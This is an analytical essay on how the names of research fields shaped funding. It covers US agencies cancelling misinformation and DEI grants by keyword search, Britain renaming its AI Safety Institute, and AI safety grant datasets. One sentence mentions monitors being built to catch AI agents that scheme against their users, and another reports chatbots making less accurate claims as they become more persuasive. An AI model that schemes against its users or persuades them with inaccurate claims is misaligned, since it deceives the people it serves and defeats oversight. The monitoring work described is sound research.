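Many Republicans came to see the field as a way for the government to censor people indirectly, by paying academics whose work helped platforms remove posts. On 6 February 2024 a House subcommittee chaired by Jim Jordan subpoenaed NSF's records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The subcommittee had published a report on NSF's grants a few hours earlier. The report's total was nearly $40 million, including $13 million for three universities and a software company, according to the Washington Times (2024). One target was WiseDex, a tool the University of Michigan was developing with a $750,000 award. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024),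 Democrats accused Jordan of intimidating scientists.

The censorship charge was strongest against tools meant to help platforms judge posts, since a company could use them to remove lawful speech. It made little sense against Fazio's study of repetition. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, reports that *New York Times* reporters read some of the grant summaries and found none that called for censorship. Among the studies it reviewed, Indicator found none that seemed to work directly with a platform to remove content. But because all these projects shared a name, an objection to one kind could easily become a reason to cancel the others.

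### Finding grants by keyword

In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz published a report that flagged 3,483 NSF grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, for promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. His staff had searched for keywords, 699 of them according to *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026). House Science Committee Democrats pointed out in a rebuttal that the search had caught grants on biodiversity and on "female" leopard seals.

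Researchers had often used such words because NSF wanted proposals to address the subject. A 2010 law requires applicants to explain how their work could benefit society, and for years NSF counted bringing women, minorities and disabled people into science as one such benefit. A physicist could therefore have good reason to mention a summer school for girls in a proposal about lasers. According to the rebuttal, Cruz's staff made no effort to separate grants like that from research about inequality.

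Applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had changed their vocabulary too. Xie and colleagues searched new awards for 235 terms that NIH later used to screen applications, and found that the share containing at least one rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. The share also rose among the same researchers over time, which suggests that much of the change was in how people wrote. When new officials took over, wording that had been normal, and perhaps helpful, made a grant easier to flag.

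On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order against federal censorship that named misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. Other orders that week dealt with DEI and "gender ideology". NSF staff began screening existing grants in early February, using a list that closely followed Cruz's, according to news reports cited in *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026). But NSF told applicants in its guidance, "There is not a list of words" (NSF, 2025). NSF may have had no official list for new proposals, but that statement is hard to reconcile with the reported screening of existing grants.

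The same guidance says NSF will not support research with the goal of combating misinformation, disinformation or malinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech and advance "a preferred narrative". Taken literally, that allows research on why people believe false claims. It also rules out work on malinformation, a term that appeared in none of the NSF grant summaries Bainbridge searched.

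### The cancellations

NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers on 18 April 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, announced 402 cancellations and $233 million in savings. Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet listing about 430 grants worth $328 million (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). According to Bainbridge, NSF's list had 1,752 entries by 23 May. The number of cancelled or suspended grants had reportedly reached 1,996 by January 2026. Most of the early cancellations concerned DEI.

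Estimates of how much misinformation research was cancelled vary. Indicator found 136 grants, worth $93.9 million, that NSF might have cut, and wrote to the lead researcher on each. When it published, 28 had replied, and most of them had lost their grants. It eventually confirmed 25 cancellations, worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent. Indicator assumed that the researchers who had not replied had fared similarly, and estimated a total loss of about $30 million. That is probably too high, because researchers who have just lost a grant have more reason to answer a journalist. Bainbridge later found 68 cancellations among grants that used the words. Myers reports that NIH cancelled at least a dozen more projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories.

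Some of the cancelled projects had little to do with the stated reasons:

- Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, report her guess that the word "misinformation" in the summary was to blame.
- Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the same university, studied ways to get around internet censorship in China. He told Myers that officials may have seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it.
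- A study of immune cells in the retina lost $490,000. The grant mentioned the cells' "diversity", according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*, though the reason for the cut is unclear.

These explanations are guesses, because the researchers received no specific reasons. NSF normally investigates whether a researcher has broken the terms of a grant and allows an appeal. This time it said that the grants no longer served its priorities and that it was not accusing anyone of a fault, so grantees had no accusation to dispute and could not ask for a correction.

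### What the courts and Congress restored

On 23 June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that it had ended by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards within a week, about 7% of the number on its May list. Researchers elsewhere benefited only if they were part of the same projects. In August a federal judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states.

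In the NIH case, a court in Massachusetts struck down the agency's directives on DEI on 16 June and set aside the terminations based on them. Two months later the Supreme Court left the ruling against the directives in force but suspended the ruling against the terminations. NIH still restored many grants. Xie and colleagues found that NIH had at some point terminated 46.7% of the awards from 2024 that named sexual and gender minorities and were still active when Trump returned to office. By March 2026 it had possibly reinstated about three-quarters of the terminated awards.

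Congress rejected the deep cuts Trump proposed for both agencies' 2026 budgets, but Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* (2026) reports that the money was reaching scientists slowly. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that researchers were still complaining about the delays in May.

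NSF has also stopped research on grounds other than its subject. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not disclosed enough about foreign funding (Ross 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*).

In December 2025, NIH automated part of the search with software that reportedly checks applications against at least 235 terms. According to a lawsuit that Xie and colleagues quote, NIH built the tool from words that appeared often in the grants it had terminated that year. If so, any grants that NIH terminated by mistake also influenced which terms the software looks for.

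### Taking the words out

NIH also gave some researchers a way to keep their money. In March 2025, it issued guidance telling staff to look for projects that did not support DEI but contained language related to it, and to ask for a new version without that language. Xie and colleagues examined 5,461 continuing projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of the 235 terms. A year later, 39.7% of the summaries contained none of the terms, compared with 0.08% of such summaries the year before.

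Whoever edited the summaries seems to have paid some attention to what the words meant in context. They removed the terms from 2.4% of summaries that used them only incidentally, as in "a minority of cells", and from 40.6% of those that used them in the sense officials were looking for. The public records do not show whether researchers or NIH staff made each change.

Rewording had a side effect, because NIH uses software to analyze the same text and calculate how much it spends on each subject. Xie and colleagues looked for projects that NIH had labeled as minority health research in 2024 and whose clinical trials or published articles showed that they did involve a racial or ethnic minority. The table shows what happened to the label in 2025.

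| Summary in 2025 | Projects | Kept the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67 | 66 |
| Reworded, but still named the group | 38 | 35 |
| No longer named the group | 20 | 3 |

NIH was still funding all of these projects, but its published total for minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. Most of that fall was probably real, since relabelled projects accounted for only about a fifth of the net drop in the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed. But someone who saw only the totals could not tell how much of the fall came from relabelling.

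It is harder to establish whether the research stayed the same under the new wording. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a minority group. In 49, the edit changed a stated aim or another substantive part of the study, and in 20 it changed only the wording. But eight of the 17 projects in the table that lost both the name and the label still had a trial under way in September 2026 that named the group in its entry rules. At least some scientists seem to have carried on much as before, though a registry entry does not show what they do each day.

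Rewording a grant protected it less when officials objected to the people being studied. Even after Xie and colleagues accounted for the number of listed words, the type of grant and the NIH institute that funded it, projects naming sexual and gender minorities were 37.8 percentage points more likely to be terminated. The difference for projects naming Black people was close to zero.

Some academics changed what they wrote without any official asking them to. Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually post these papers before a journal reviews them, and the government has no direct say over their content. After the lists of flagged words became public in early 2025, the share of papers using those words about gender, race or the environment fell 2.5 percentage points at universities that depend heavily on federal research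 money, relative to other American universities. Excluding papers that acknowledged federal funding gave a similar result.

About half of that decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so economists probably did more than swap synonyms. The evidence is weaker for individuals, because when Rohner and colleagues classified each author only by their own university, the effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

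No comparable figures exist for misinformation research, and most of what is known comes from people in the field. In *The Future of Online Misinformation Research*, Chou (2026) describes the changes at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, where she worked until January 2026. Staff paused projects, deleted words and suggested that researchers "clean up" their applications. The first grant she lost had "misinformation" in its title. She also recalls NIH cancelling communication research in 2023, under Biden, because its leaders feared controversy and thought it best to stop the work or at least rename it.

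Outside government, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, renamed its "Misinformation Fingerprints" database "False Claim Fingerprints". Its staff thought the new phrase was more precise and harder for partisans to misuse, according to Gulfshore Business' *In a hyperpolarized climate, some US researchers are abandoning the label "disinformation"*. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objects in the same article that no common word besides "disinformation" conveys an intention to deceive. If thousands of fake accounts post the same lie at once, "false claim" describes the post but not the campaign. NewsGuard can probably manage with the narrower phrase because it checks individual claims, but someone investigating a foreign government's fake accounts would lose more by using it.

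### "Safety" becomes "security" in Britain

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that his government's new AI Safety Institute would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

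Kyle nonetheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". If Hogarth meant that the institute had focused only on security, Sunak's description of the remit contradicts him, as does the institute's earlier work. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects.

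Critics worried about different harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, was concerned about bias and asked whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was removing from the remit. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) focuses more on malfunction. "Security" usually implies an attacker, and each harm on the government's new list has a perpetrator, but a model running a power grid may fail without one. The article compares focusing on security to worrying only about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the airplane. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that officials might approve military uses of AI after superficial checks in the name of security.

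The worry that the institute would neglect malfunction has mostly not come true. Kyle wrote in his letter that some risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and the institute launched the Alignment Project a few months later. It also kept supporting its systemic safety grants, which fund some of the work closest to the power-grid example. Meyer's early report that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok" turned out to be wrong.

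Some work close to misinformation also continued. In December 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* in *Science*. In the experiments, chatbots tried to change the political views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Sunak could have cited this as research on misinformation, but under the new remit it counted as research on persuasion.

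Birtwistle's complaint about bias is better supported. Kyle wrote that his department was addressing bias through work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are trustworthy, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, a small fraction of the Alignment Project's budget. Work on bias continued in another part of the department, but the move separated it from the institute, which had a larger budget and better access to AI companies.

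Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump, since Britain and the United States had both refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris that week. The timing is consistent with this, but Kyle gave other reasons, including a "clear upward trend" in AI abilities relevant to national security.

### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had revised its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them. It also dropped a request for tools to trace where digital content comes from, and asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Under the earlier agreement NIST had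 encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender or age, but it now used "bias" mainly to mean a model's political slant.

That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The tasks he gave it were largely about national security, such as testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had already worked on these. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

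The centre still studied false information. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. One test counted how many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives each model repeated, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. A university researcher who proposed the same test to NSF would have risked rejection by calling it a study of misinformation.

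## Whether the names caused the funding

American officials chose grants to cancel partly by searching for particular words, so a name can clearly cause researchers to lose funding. It is harder to show that a name attracts funding, because a topic often gets a name, a committed donor and its first newspaper headlines within a few years of each other, and any of these could explain the grants that follow.

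Four explanations for the growth of AI safety funding predict different orders of events.

| Explanation | What should come first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| A name drew the money | Researchers agree on a label | Funders list the label in calls, and people they did not already know win grants |
| A public shock did | A dramatic event, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | Money rises for many topics at about the same time, whatever their names |
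| A donor was already convinced | A donor decides that the problem matters | A few trusted groups get grants before the topic has many papers or a settled name |
| The work became useful to companies | A method improves a product | Papers and company spending grow quickly, with little charitable money |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a government that wants to be seen acting after a shock may copy an institution that already has a name. The order of events can rule out a name as the cause of money that arrived before it, but can't on its own confirm that the name caused money that arrived later.

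### Four topics in order

A dataset from July 2026 can be used to check whether the name or the funding came first for several topics. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and 79 grants worth about $764 million. It also includes counts of papers in a large online archive whose titles or abstracts contain certain phrases.

| Papers per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2021–2025 |
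|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | 10-fold |
| Learning from human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 | 71-fold |
| All AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | 11-fold |

Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, was growing before ChatGPT. The number of papers doubled from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, and has since kept pace with AI safety as a whole. Grants do not seem to have led this growth, since the dataset has only $1.04 million for the topic. The author calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

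The true gap is much smaller, because the dataset either leaves out some large grants or files them under a broader heading. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 to the research group EleutherAI for interpretability work led by Nora Belrose, more than twice the dataset's figure for the whole topic. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University large language model interpretability research 2024* (2024) records another $1,095,017 for David Bau's research, and *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group interpretability work* records $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records an earlier grant of $116,072 to Northeastern. Open Philanthropy also recommended $70,000 for the researcher Neel Nanda and $50,000 for FAR AI, a safety research group.

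These six grants total about $4.7 million, which reduces the gap from 37 to about eight. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company. The dataset lists that investment separately because investors expect a return, and it omits what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams. The research may therefore have run ahead of charitable grants but not of total funding.

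For the paper counts, searching for "interpretability" brought in so much ordinary machine learning that the author switched to narrower phrases such as "mechanistic interpretability". Those phrases would miss the same work done a few years earlier under another description. The rise from 69 papers to 657 therefore combines growth in the research with the spread of its name, and a test of the naming explanation has to separate the two.

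Another count avoids this problem by having a language model read the title and abstract of every paper at three large machine learning conferences. Interpretability makes up more than a quarter of the safety papers at those conferences. Among the 2026 safety papers with full text available, fewer than one in six had an identifiable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. This check misses some links, but most of the researchers probably did not need an "AI safety" grant to do the work.

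Learning from human feedback fits the commercial explanation best. Researchers published the basic method in 2017, and few others wrote about it for the next five years. The number of publications on it then rose more than sixfold in 2023, while the number on AI safety as a whole only doubled. A public shock alone should have raised the topics more evenly. The dataset has no grants for this topic, but companies had just seen from ChatGPT that the method could help turn a language model into a popular product.

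Two things weaken this conclusion. The search terms include newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that had no name in 2021, so the early counts are bound to look low. Also, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for general support in March 2017, a few months before researchers there and at DeepMind published their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A convinced donor may therefore have helped pay for the method's invention, even if companies were the reason it spread.

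Funding for evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially anything dangerous, seems to fit the naming explanation better, but the shock explanation also predicts most of it. Beth Barnes founded ARC Evals, a group that runs such tests, in 2022, and the dataset has no grants for the topic until 2024. The grants total $96.7 million, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of that is for public bodies in Canada, Australia, the EU and the United States that governments set up after ChatGPT was released.

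The total for evaluations also depends on how one person sorted the entries. The author put Canada's AI safety institute under evaluations, but put the £100 million that Britain gave its AI taskforce under "field-building", although the institute that grew out of the taskforce also tests models. Moving the £100 million to evaluations would more than double that total and make the funding start earlier, in 2023.

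A smaller part of the evaluations money did come through calls that used the word "evaluation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, names 11 grantees sharing more than $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants followed calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, and "AI Agent Evaluation and Synthetic Content". One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Another, the California Institute of Technology, is using AI to detect dangerous proteins. The dataset counts the whole sum as evaluations, although detecting a biological threat is different from testing a model.

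Yearly funding for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, which the author attributes to ChatGPT. But it had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year. The author's summary also leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. At least one donor was therefore convinced well before the public was paying attention. Governance funding also grew ahead of the number of governance papers, as the donor explanation predicts.

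### Labels that came after the grants

Grants to Redwood Research show how a dataset sorted by label can mislead anyone testing the effect of labels. Under "AI control", the dataset lists $9.4 million to Redwood from Open Philanthropy in 2021, along with $10.7 million in 2022 and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund. Redwood had a formal research agenda on control only by 2023. The donors were backing a team that had not yet settled on the name, although a table of totals makes the grants look like a response to it.

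Changes in donors' wealth also affected funding. The FTX fund gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022. The money stopped when FTX went bankrupt that November, although nobody had renamed the field or shown that the problem was less serious.

The dataset has other limits that make it better for checking dates than for measuring causes. One person chose the events and categories. The author documented recent years in much more detail than early ones, so the rise in recorded events partly reflects more thorough searching. Keyword counts are reliable only if a word keeps its meaning, and the meaning of "alignment" has changed. The author acknowledges most of these problems and warns that any account of causes is interpretation.

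### How much money there was

The dataset's $764 million is far below what funders have spent. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 alone, nearly as much as the $177 million in itemised grants the dataset lists for it over all years. The funder committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would exceed the dataset's total for all funders combined since 2005.

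The scopes do not match exactly. The dataset also has a separate series of annual totals for Open Philanthropy, which peaks at $81.7 million in 2021 and falls to about $28 million in 2024. This decline probably comes from counting a narrower set of grants, since Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is six times as large. It probably doesn't show that the largest donor lost interest just as the public became interested.

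Other large entries are more reliable but still need qualifying. The dataset's figure of $34.9 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 matches the fund's announcement, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that only about 86% of the money went to AI, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and a mixture of other causes. The dataset's $144 million for that fund since 2020 therefore overstates what it gave to AI safety. The $159 million for Britain's institute combines the taskforce's budget with the Alignment Project, and a government's budget for its own staff is not a grant.

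*AI safety funder bulletin* lists donations across the field totaling roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected donations of about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many entries are estimates, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The list covers only philanthropy, not government funding or companies' own research. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 total.

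When one funder provides that much, its reasons matter more than any trend across the field. Coefficient Giving says it has grown because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing rapid technical progress and AI companies' revenue. It also wants the field to be ready for new donors. Funders' explanations of their own decisions can be flattering, but how it now makes some grants fits this explanation. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. A label in a call for proposals is unlikely to have had much influence on that decision.

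The name may still have mattered earlier. Donors had to hear of the problem somehow, and a shared term may have helped them find the researchers. Public attention may also have sped up the research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, so it was growing quickly before ChatGPT could have had much effect. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put growth from 2018 to 2023 at 312%, with safety still only about 2% of AI research. The dataset's counts more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024, which looks more like a response to a shock.

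### What disease campaigns did to research budgets

Medical research allows a better test of what organised support for a category can do, because diseases have settled names, official death counts and long records of federal funding. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) compared 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Comparing many diseases avoids the weakness of studying one successful campaign, which Best has criticised in other research on social problems.

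Groups campaigning about a single disease won more federal research money for it and changed how officials divided up the rest. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, campaigners persuaded policymakers to think of patients, instead of researchers, as the beneficiaries of research funding. Policymakers then had a reason to compare diseases by dollars spent per death.

Suppose one disease kills 10,000 people a year and gets $100 million for research, while another kills 1,000 and gets $30 million. The first gets $10,000 per death and the second $30,000, so campaigners for the first can argue that it is underfunded even though it gets more than three times as much money. A disease that disables people without killing them would do badly if funding were judged per death, however well known its name.

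AI harms have no agreed unit of measurement, so a funder's beliefs, for example about how likely extinction is, influence AI budgets more than they would if there were one.

Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat later studied 955 rare diseases. NYU Stern reports that they too found that lobbying affected NIH grants, and that lobbying may have been useful partly because it gave officials information. They tested their keywords in an appendix to *Can private money buy public science?*, comparing their search-based funding figures for 33 diseases with NIH's official figures for 2008. The AI safety dataset has no official categories to check against.

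These studies still cannot show that naming a problem brings in money, because the diseases already had names and the variation was in how hard people campaigned. Campaigners may also choose diseases on which scientists expect progress, and if so, some of the money would have come anyway. The evidence supports the more limited claim that an organised group can get more money for a recognised category and change the terms on which officials compare it with others.

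Campaigners also favour some categories over others. Swarthmore's *Spending Strategy*, an article on Best's later book about disease campaigns, reports that they tend to choose narrow categories and neglect stigmatised diseases other than HIV/AIDS.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics of AI safety think its name brought in money and attention at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

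The participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. The first two rows compare the February 2024 experiment with the one in June, and the last two compare May with June.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
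| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual cut-off and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm, but the experiments show no consistent sign of distraction. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones throughout.

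None of this shows whether the harms compete for funding. Someone filling in a questionnaire can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a programme officer cannot spend the same $10 million on both. Most of the participants will also never decide on a research grant, and they answered straight after reading a few headlines, whereas a funder may hear the same argument from colleagues for years.

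Philanthropic money has diverged from public concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public debate about AI, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work, but their result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. If donors had simply followed public opinion, much more of their money would have gone to present harms.

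Whether a grant for one problem takes money from another depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. Coefficient Giving also pays for work on global health and farm animals, so if it had not been concerned about advanced AI, it might have spent the money on those causes and still given little to research on biased hiring software. Competition is more plausible inside NSF, where fairness and safety programmes both drew on the agency's budget. NSF announced its last fairness awards in 2022 and opened its safety programme in 2023. This timing suggests that safety may have displaced fairness, but Open Philanthropy supplied about $5 million of the safety programme's $20 million, and NSF might not have spent its own share on fairness.

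Finding out whether the names caused the funding would require individual funders' budget records, including the proposals they rejected. A researcher could then check whether fairness applications succeeded less often once a safety programme opened in the same department, compared with departments where none opened.

### An experiment on labels

A funder could measure the effect of a name much more directly by sending the same proposal to reviewers under different labels. The computer scientist with a method for finding age discrimination in hiring software would be a good subject, because her project could honestly be called either "AI safety" or "AI fairness". The experiment would run as follows:

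1. Collect proposals that fit both labels, and prepare two versions of each that differ only in the title and the name of the programme.
2. Assign reviewers at random, so that each sees only one version of any proposal.
3. Ask them to score the proposals and then divide a fixed budget among them.
4. Compare the scores and awards for each proposal under its two labels.

The budget matters because it forces reviewers to make a choice that Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not face. A third version with no label would show whether one name helps or the other hurts. The funder would need roughly 400 reviews under each of the two labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation in reviewers' scores. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, so each would have to read 11 or 12 proposals.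 That is feasible, although repeated reviews by the same people provide less information than the same number of reviews by different people.

This would still not measure how a label affects who applies. That effect may be larger, since Myers found that calls mainly attract scientists already close to the topic. The funder could test it separately by advertising one programme under two names to randomly chosen university departments.

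A real funding round has some of the features needed to test whether names affect funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund used three panels of evaluators, called Main, Fairness and Freedom, to advise Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants. Applicants could flag their work for the Fairness panel, the Freedom panel or both, but all three panels could consider any fully eligible application. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the results.

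| Panel | Evaluators | Amount expected beforehand | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $15.0 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $14.0 million |

A further $3.6 million came from averaging all the evaluators' judgements. Funding totals by the applicants' own labels suggest that "fairness" is not a bad label for a project, although the table could suggest it is. Applications flagged only for fairness got $3.6 million, compared with $1.1 million for those flagged only for freedom, and those flagged for both got $10.7 million. None of these totals gives a success rate without the number of applications in each group.

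The people on a panel seem to have mattered more than the applicant's label. The Centre for the Governance of AI got $318,000 from the Fairness panel, $7,000 from Freedom and nothing from Main. A group that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems got just over $1 million from Freedom, $12,000 from Main and nothing from Fairness. Some of these differences may exaggerate how much the panels disagreed, because evaluators judged the value of each additional dollar and so had less reason to support a group that others were already funding.

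Tallinn also decided how far to defer to each evaluator, so the Fairness panel's low total could reflect his view of its members, their caution or the applications they preferred. In this round, different reviewers judged the same applications. Testing the effect of naming would require the same reviewers to judge them under different labels.

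## Which harms the categories leave out

A funder can test two labels only on proposals that researchers have already written, and some harms never become the subject of a proposal. Other harms have a name and a small literature but seldom appear in laws or calls for proposals. Leaving a harm out may be a mistake or a sensible decision to let someone better placed deal with it.

### What makes a harm easy to carve

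The COMPAS software was a convenient target for complaint. It was the single identifiable source of the harm, the victims were identifiable defendants, and wrong flags could be counted. The developer could supply a remedy by changing the scoring, and civil rights groups provided an organised constituency. For some other harms, a funder can supply the remedy, for example by paying for a better test.

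Few harms have all five features. The table applies them to four that fit the existing categories badly.

| Harm | One source | Identifiable victims | Countable event | Remedy from a developer or funder | Organised constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor conditions for data workers | Partly: contractors stand between them and AI firms | Yes | Pay is countable, trauma less so | Developers could pay more | Small unions |
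| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Everyone, mostly in the future | No | Hardly any | A few researchers |
| Concentration of power | A few firms and governments | Most of the public | No agreed threshold | Developers have little reason to offer one | Competition and labour groups, with other priorities |
| Harm from many interacting AI systems | No | Depends on the case | Sometimes, as in a market crash | Only where one party controls the systems | A few researchers |

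Data workers label text and images to train AI systems, or rate the answers that models give. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI contractor. That May, more than 150 moderators and data workers met in Nairobi and agreed to form a union. Their problem has most of the five features, so it should be fairly easy to separate out and name. But it fits the categories badly because most definitions of AI harm start from what a finished system does to people, and labelling happens earlier. Raji and Dobbe are an exception, since they counted labellers' low pay among the harms of building AI.

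Concentration of power is harder to define. The companies involved are easy to name, but each step towards dominance, such as a larger data centre or a new government contract, looks like ordinary business success. Nobody has agreed how much of a country's computing power one company may own before its share counts as a harm.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

Researchers have often divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, leading people to look for a bad user to punish or a careless engineer to train. They proposed also looking at structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings of the people who build and use technology.

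Their test is to imagine that one person or company had behaved differently. If the danger would have been much smaller, the misuse or accident view is probably enough to explain it. If someone else would soon have done the same thing, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

One example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though others dispute it. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence if it helped one country track another's missile submarines. The second country might then feel pressure to strike early in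 a crisis, even if neither side had put AI in charge of a weapon.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better object recognition would not have removed these pressures.

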